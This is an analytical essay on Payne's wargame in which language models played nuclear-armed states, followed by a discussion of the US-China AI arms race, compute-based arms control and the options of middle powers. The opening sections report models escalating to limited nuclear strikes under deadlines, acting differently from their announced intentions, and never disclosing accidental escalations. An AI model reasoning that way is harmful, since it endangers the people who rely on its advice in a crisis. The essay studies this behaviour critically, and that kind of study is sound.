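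On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move and announced an intention. They then chose their actions simultaneously, and these could differ from what they had announced. Their 30 options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, following the "escalation ladder" of the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn. To simulate accidents, the software sometimes replaced a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one and told only the side that had chosen it.

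Deadlines changed the results dramatically, as the games between different models show:

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was cautious, and its opponents exploited this. When a deadline made defeat imminent, it became willing to use nuclear weapons. In one game, it reasoned on the last turn that it would otherwise certainly lose, launched a limited nuclear strike and won. Payne suggests that training for safe behaviour gave the model a high threshold for escalation, but not an absolute limit. But the deadline games involved different crises, some with higher stakes, so the deadline may not account for the whole change.

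The evidence for an advantage to the aggressor is much weaker. The side playing State Alpha was always the aggressor, and it won 10 of the 18 games between different models. Payne calls this a modest but consistent advantage, though a fair coin would land heads at least ten times in 18 tosses about 41 per cent of the time. Both sides moved at once, so the result is also weak evidence on whether striking first helps. The aggressor also always had the larger nuclear arsenal, so the games cannot show whether any advantage came from aggression or from the arsenal.

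Payne also argues that credibility can encourage aggression. Opponents came to count on GPT-5.2's restraint, so its nuclear superiority did not deter them. Claude usually did what it announced when the stakes were low, but often went further once a crisis turned nuclear. When Claude played itself, both sides were highly credible and the game ended in seven turns. Payne infers that mutual credibility can speed up a conflict. But GPT-5.2 was also highly credible when it played itself, and that game lasted 40 turns without a nuclear strike. The two games suggest that what a player credibly commits to doing matters more than credibility itself.

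Nuclear threats rarely worked in the simulation, and no model chose any of the eight options for making concessions. Accidents occurred in 18 games, but no model told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended, and opponents tended to treat accidents as deliberate.

Accounts of the experiment differ on whether the models threatened to use nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of games or actually used them, and the paper gives that figure for both. Both sides made nuclear signals, such as announcing that they were considering nuclear weapons, in 95 per cent of games. In the same share of games, at least one side reached or passed the rung for a limited nuclear strike, and Payne describes this as tactical nuclear use. But two of the higher rungs are threats against cities, and Payne says that a side made such threats three times before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. Actual use, though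 very common, may therefore have been below 95 per cent.

Payne concludes that the taboo against using nuclear weapons did little to restrain the models, which mostly treated limited strikes as a bargaining tool. All-out nuclear war was rarer, occurring three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases an accident escalated GPT-5.2's action beyond what it had chosen.

### Whether the models or the rules caused the escalation

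Payne's game rewarded escalation. The side that chose the more extreme action in a turn generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. The models did not see the numerical values of their options, but they could see who was gaining territory. A player who made concessions would lose territory to one who did not, so the lack of concessions is less puzzling than Payne suggests.

Some of the instructions also gave the models a reason to strike first. In one scenario, they were told that whoever struck first would probably survive and that whoever hesitated faced annihilation. Gemini deliberately began an all-out nuclear war on the fourth turn of that scenario. Because the game stipulated the first-strike advantage, Gemini's decision is not evidence that such an advantage exists in the real world.

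League and Dawson (2026) used a different design in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* They are analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. Their AI players led two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute, set their own goals and described their moves freely. The players avoided war, even when one side received additional tactical nuclear weapons. When the analysts told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, nuclear war followed.

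League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and their design differed from Payne's in more than one way, so they do not claim to have found the cause. They also discuss a rival explanation from Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, who think the models learned to escalate from training texts full of deterrence theory and coercive strategy.

Payne's own experiments give some support to the idea that the design matters. Claude Sonnet 4 took part in both the 2025 study and the nuclear simulation. In the English-language scenarios of the 2025 study, the models almost never chose the most forceful option, and Payne called warnings about escalation by language models overly simplistic. In the simulation, Claude reached or passed the rung for limited nuclear use in 86 per cent of its games. The 2025 study asked for a single decision and offered a safe way to gain territory, while the simulation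 was a repeated contest that a restrained player could easily lose.

More games would make Payne's results more precise, but would not remove a bias in the rules. Newer models have since replaced the three he tested and may behave differently. No people played the game for comparison. Payne cites a study by Max Lamparth and colleagues that found language models were more aggressive than national security experts, but in a different exercise, a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

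For real governments, the most useful finding is that a model's restraint in one situation does not reliably predict what it will recommend in another. An official who had seen GPT-5.2 only in games without deadlines would have badly misjudged it. The simulation cannot show whether real states would gain by striking first, because that depends on sensors, weapons and warning times, which Payne set in the game. It also leaves out the domestic politics, military advisers and private diplomacy that influence leaders in a crisis. Payne says nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions.

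League and Dawson propose running a single model through one scenario a few hundred times, varying whether it sets its own goals and whether it chooses from a menu of moves. This would help show how much of the escalation comes from the game rather than the model.

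## The US-China arms race and the position of allies

Nobody knows how far AI will favour attack, or how large a lead would have to be to matter in war. Payne thinks this uncertainty helps explain why the United States and China are in an arms race. He told the Carnegie Council in 2021 that AI could greatly increase fighting power, that neither country knows by how much or who will use it better, and that each fears falling behind. He compared the mood in Washington with that of the late 1950s, when Americans worried that the Soviet Union had opened a "missile gap". The United States was in fact ahead, but the fear still drove its spending.

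Payne described the race but said that whether there should be one was "a separate issue". Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst, denies that there is an arms race. Verity Harding, a former technology executive, thinks talk of a race helps create one.

### Whether it is an arms race

Scharre led the Pentagon team that wrote the first American policy on autonomous weapons. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), he argues, as Horowitz does, that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, not a weapon. Countries may be racing to adopt it across their economies, and he thinks the resulting growth could matter more in the long run than any military use. But he uses "arms race" only for rival states that raise their military spending abnormally fast in response to each other, a definition he takes from Michael Wallace. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 per cent a year after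 inflation, and arms-race growth at over 10 per cent.

Spending on military AI fell far short of what would raise the American defence budget by 10 per cent in a year. One estimate put defence spending on AI research at $5 billion in 2020, about 0.7 per cent of a $700 billion budget. Doubling it would have raised the whole budget by only 0.7 per cent, and 10 per cent growth from AI alone would have required an increase to $75 billion. In October 2025 Scharre told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez that the share was still only about 1 per cent. He prefers to call the contest an "adoption competition", won by the country whose institutions learn to use AI best.

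Payne replies that a technology can have many civilian uses and still set off an arms race. AI may have a profound effect on fighting power, as Scharre has said, and nobody knows who will benefit most. Payne thinks that is enough to make states arm against each other. Scharre agrees that states are in a security dilemma, so he and Payne differ mainly over whether to call the result an arms race.

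Scharre is right about the defence budget, but it is a poor measure when companies do most of the research. He acknowledges that private investment is much larger, and treats this as further evidence against an *arms* race because most of the money does not go into weapons. Yet commercial models have military uses, as Claude's role in the Iran operations showed. A government therefore has reason to worry when a rival's companies build such models, however little the rival's defence ministry spends.

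Scharre also thinks the competition is dangerous whatever it is called. If one side automates its forces to react faster, the other may feel obliged to do the same, leaving both with less control over a war and neither with an advantage, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Haste can also lead militaries to skip tests. While developing the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft with tilting rotors, the American military ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow problem, which later caused a crash that killed 19 people.

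Scharre cites the political scientist Charles Glaser, who argues that arming can be rational even when a rival will respond, but that in other cases restraint or arms control would serve a state better. Payne's account explains why states race, but it does not establish whether AI is a case for competing or for restraint.

### Whether talk of a race creates one

Harding ran global public policy at Google DeepMind from 2016 to 2020 and now directs a project on AI and geopolitics at Cambridge. Her project published the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), a collection of essays disputing that AI is a contest only one country can win. Harding accepts that countries will compete, but Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* reports that she considers the arms-race story a self-fulfilling prophecy. She argues that leaders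 who believe they are in a life-or-death race will refuse to slow down or help anyone else, and that because AI has no finish line, they will never reach a point where they can stop.

She also thinks the story serves particular interests. In an interview with Khalili (2026), *This Former DeepMind Exec Thinks the AI Arms Race Could End in Disaster*, she said that some people sincerely believed democracies should control a dangerous technology, while opponents of regulation found it useful to say that any new rule would let China win. AI companies also gain influence, because they can present themselves as the only ones able to manage such a powerful technology. In the collection, the historian Lawrence Freedman makes the related point that domestic pressures can drive such competitions as much as real strategic need does.

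Harding's argument is compatible with Payne's claim that a race exists, since a self-fulfilling prophecy does come true. The two differ on what keeps the race going. If the main causes are language and domestic politics, leaders could calm it by talking and acting differently. But if, as Payne thinks, the main cause is uncertainty about what a rival can do, softer language will achieve little unless each side can also check the other's capabilities.

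Harding prefers a comparison with the Space Race, in which diplomacy turned a rivalry into shared rules. The Outer Space Treaty, which banned nuclear weapons in orbit, dates from 1967, two years before the first Moon landing. This supports her view that rivals can agree on rules. It also suggests they can do so while openly racing, so the word "race" may matter less than she thinks.

### Whether arms control could work

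Payne told the Carnegie Council that he did not expect states to agree on arms control for AI. He gave three reasons. First, AI is a range of techniques, which makes it hard to define in a treaty. Even to ban machines from making life-and-death decisions, states would have to agree on where the decision happens. The pilot of an F-35 fighter fires the missile, but software has already combined the sensor data and shaped what the pilot sees. Second, outsiders would struggle to observe compliance, because a secret AI weapon needs far less infrastructure than a secret nuclear weapon. Third, a state could break the agreement with a single software upload, and large military gains would tempt it to do so.

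These objections apply well to the software on a drone, but less well to the data centres and chips behind today's leading models. Payne himself observed in 2018 that states eventually managed to monitor the large industrial sites needed for nuclear weapons. Scharre told the Carnegie Council in about 2024 that advanced chips could play a role similar to enriched uranium and plutonium. The most capable models need tens of thousands of these chips, which a single company in Taiwan makes with technology from only the United States, Japan and the Netherlands.

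A treaty could therefore apply to any data centre above a certain amount of computing power, without defining AI. Such data centres are also hard to hide because they use so much electricity. If each chip draws a kilowatt, 100,000 of them need 100 megawatts, before counting the cooling. But inspectors would still have to learn what the chips are doing, because the same hardware could be training a model for hospitals or one for finding submarines.

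Payne's point about uploads still holds, because an army can adapt and run an open-weight model without a giant data centre. Scharre accepts that chip controls would not affect 99 per cent of AI applications, and regards this as an advantage because everyday uses would stay unrestricted. But so would simple targeting software for drones. Chip controls might therefore slow the race to build the most advanced models while doing almost nothing to limit autonomous weapons.

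Politics is another obstacle. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, Ferguson (2026) describes two "barely controlled" races, one between companies and one between superpowers, and sees little sign of an arms control agreement.

Rivals can sometimes cooperate without inspections. Scharre's example is the permissive action link, a device that prevents anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The United States shared this technology with its competitors because it did not want a rogue Soviet commander to use a bomb. An AI equivalent might be a method for keeping autonomous weapons from exceeding their orders. A state could share such a method even with a rival it distrusts, since the state itself would be safer if the rival used it.

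### Attacking a rival's AI

If states cannot limit a rival's AI by agreement, they may consider force. Payne warned in 2018 that AI could revive nuclear-era fears of blackmail by states that have the technology and of preventive strikes by states afraid of what a rival would do with it. In his most dangerous scenario, one power threatens to dominate and its rivals take great risks to stop it.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, builds a theory of deterrence on a similar fear. Superintelligence here means AI that far surpasses people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a state seeking dominance through such AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. Rivals could begin with covert cyberattacks and, if those failed, bomb the data centres. The three writers call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction,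 after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and expect the threat to discourage states from seeking dominance this way. Payne does not compare his argument with theirs. He treats preventive strikes as a danger, whereas they hope the threat of such strikes will keep the peace.

Jason Ross Arnold (2025) replies in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* that this kind of deterrence requires each state to see how close its rivals are to superintelligence. Counting chips and data centres may not reveal this. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised many observers in January 2025 with a strong model that had needed relatively little computing power. A state could therefore miss a real breakthrough, or attack because of one that had not happened.

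Arnold's objection is serious. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for a visible attack, while this scheme requires a government to act on a guess about research in progress. The scheme could also undermine arms control. Data centres are easy to inspect because they are large and use a lot of power, but this also makes them easy to bomb, so a government that feared attack would have good reason to hide or disperse its chips. China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, so either would take an enormous risk by bombing the other. Covert sabotage seems more likely between them, and open attack more likely against a weaker country.

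### Client states and sealed systems

Payne argued in 2018 that a state with advanced AI can send machines into a dangerous operation, while an ally without it must still send people and may prefer to stay out. The leading power might still want that ally's political support, because an operation looks more legitimate when other countries endorse it. Payne thinks such allies could become client states that lend their approval, contribute no forces and in effect disarm. He calls this arrangement a "Pax AI", a peace that the leading AI power maintains, as Rome maintained the Pax Romana.

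Payne says states that fall behind can either balance against the leading power or bandwagon with it. He thinks balancing is difficult because the leading power has better technology. He adds that geography and culture, including ideology, can give a state reasons for either choice.

Balancing may be more feasible than Payne suggests, at least for a state that only needs to make attacking it expensive. Scharre told Rodriguez that Ukraine spent a few tens of millions of dollars on small drone boats and used them to sink or damage Russian warships worth hundreds of millions. But Russia is not a leading AI power, so the example shows only what cheap machines can do against a larger conventional navy.

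Some allies also have more influence than the term "client state" implies. The Netherlands and Japan supply technology that American AI companies cannot easily replace, and Taiwan makes the chips. A country with nothing comparable to withhold is much closer to the client state Payne describes.

In 2021 Payne told the Carnegie Council that, for countries that import weapons, buying military equipment was becoming more like leasing a car. His father used to tinker under the bonnet, but Payne never opens his and returns the car to the supplier. A country that imports an AI system gets a "black box" that it may not control or fully understand. It also depends on the supplier long after the sale, because the system is only as good as its last upgrade.

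In June 2026 the American government showed how quickly it could cut off customers around the world from American AI models. On 12 June it ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. The order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Martin (2026) reported the next day in *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban* that the company had responded by cutting off access. Rasser (2026) notes in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that two of America's most capable models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days.

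The government then allowed the company to supply certain trusted partners. By early July, when NATO leaders were about to meet in Ankara, Washington was deciding which allies could use the models most capable of cyber operations, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit*. Months later, as Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI...*, the government had still not published its new framework, and it was unclear whether the framework would stop companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

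These events support Payne's warning about dependence and in one way go beyond it. He worried that a buyer's equipment would slowly fall behind without upgrades, but a customer who uses a model over the internet can lose access to it overnight. The shutdown was worldwide, however, so it was not simply a way of putting pressure on allies.

A country can reduce this risk by running an open-weight model on its own computers, since nobody can switch off a copy it already has. But the best open-weight models are Chinese, which may be awkward for a member of NATO. The country would also still depend on the developer for the next version.

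### Britain and the other middle powers

Payne applied these concerns to his own country in *AI Technologies and National Security*, a RUSI briefing published in April 2025. He warned that Britain might come to depend too heavily on contractors or allies for critical AI, and so lose some freedom to act. Britain has fewer large technology companies than the United States or China, expensive energy and computing, and too few AI specialists who understand defence. Payne judged that Britain lagged both countries on most important measures of AI infrastructure.

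Payne was more optimistic in 2021, when he counted Britain among the likely winners. By 2025 he treated the United States and China as the two leaders and Britain as at risk of dependence. He had also adopted Scharre's comparison of AI, as a general-purpose technology, to electricity or the steam engine, which he considered similar in some ways.

He recommended investing in talent and research, working closely with allies, and helping to set international norms. He remained doubtful about binding agreements on battlefield AI because states fear falling behind, but norms are less demanding than a treaty with inspections. He also advised the government to prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of intellectual tasks. He wrote that the global balance of power could shift dramatically if one state had a monopoly on AGI.

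The British government has since moved in a similar direction. In a speech at RUSI in April 2026, the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, called for a "decisive shift" towards investment in British AI and greater national control over it.

Others are more hopeful about middle powers, countries with significant resources that cannot match the two leaders. One proposal is that they concentrate on using AI well. Leicht and Ball (2026), in *The Race Worth Winning*, argue that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting advanced AI to their governments and economies. *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* (2026), a RUSI commentary, says that models close to the leading ones are good enough for the great majority of uses, but concedes that some military tasks may require a model that is milliseconds faster than the enemy's. Payne had such tasks in mind when he distinguished the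 best algorithm from the rest.

Deployment can also increase dependence. A shutdown like the one in June 2026 would do far more damage to a country that had built an American model into its hospitals, ports and armed forces than to one that had barely started deploying it. A country that follows this advice therefore needs a second supplier, or models it can run itself.

Specialisation is another option for middle powers. In the Bennett School of Public Policy's *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026), the economist Diane Coyle argues that the arms-race metaphor harms these countries because it makes their interests look like a choice between two sides. She notes that about two thirds of world trade in manufactured goods is in components, and that AI also relies on equipment from many countries. She recommends that governments identify their strengths and vulnerabilities, then use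 public purchasing, competition law and support for open-source models to improve their position. She counts research, finance and regulatory experience among Britain's strengths, but finds its policy incoherent because it promotes British AI companies while relaxing the enforcement of competition law against the dominant technology firms.

Coyle is mainly concerned with economic security, but a specialism that earns a country money may not protect its access to military AI. Dutch chip-making technology gives the Netherlands leverage because American companies would struggle without it. British expertise in financial services gives Britain much less leverage because no American weapon depends on it.

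Harding proposes that middle powers pool their resources. She told Khalili that a coalition might include Canada, France, Japan, South Korea, India and Britain. India would bring scale, Britain talent and start-ups, and Canada critical minerals. She thinks smaller countries that accept the idea of a two-sided race will end up as "vassal states" of one superpower or the other, an idea close to Payne's client states. In his terms, a coalition would be a mild form of balancing, though Harding wants its members to keep cooperating with the United States.

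A coalition could afford computing power that would be too expensive for most of its members alone, and Washington would find six countries harder to ignore than one. The coalition's weakness is that its members have different enemies and alliances. India, for example, unlike the other five, has no defence treaty with the United States. The members would have to agree in advance who could use the shared systems in a war that only some of them had joined.
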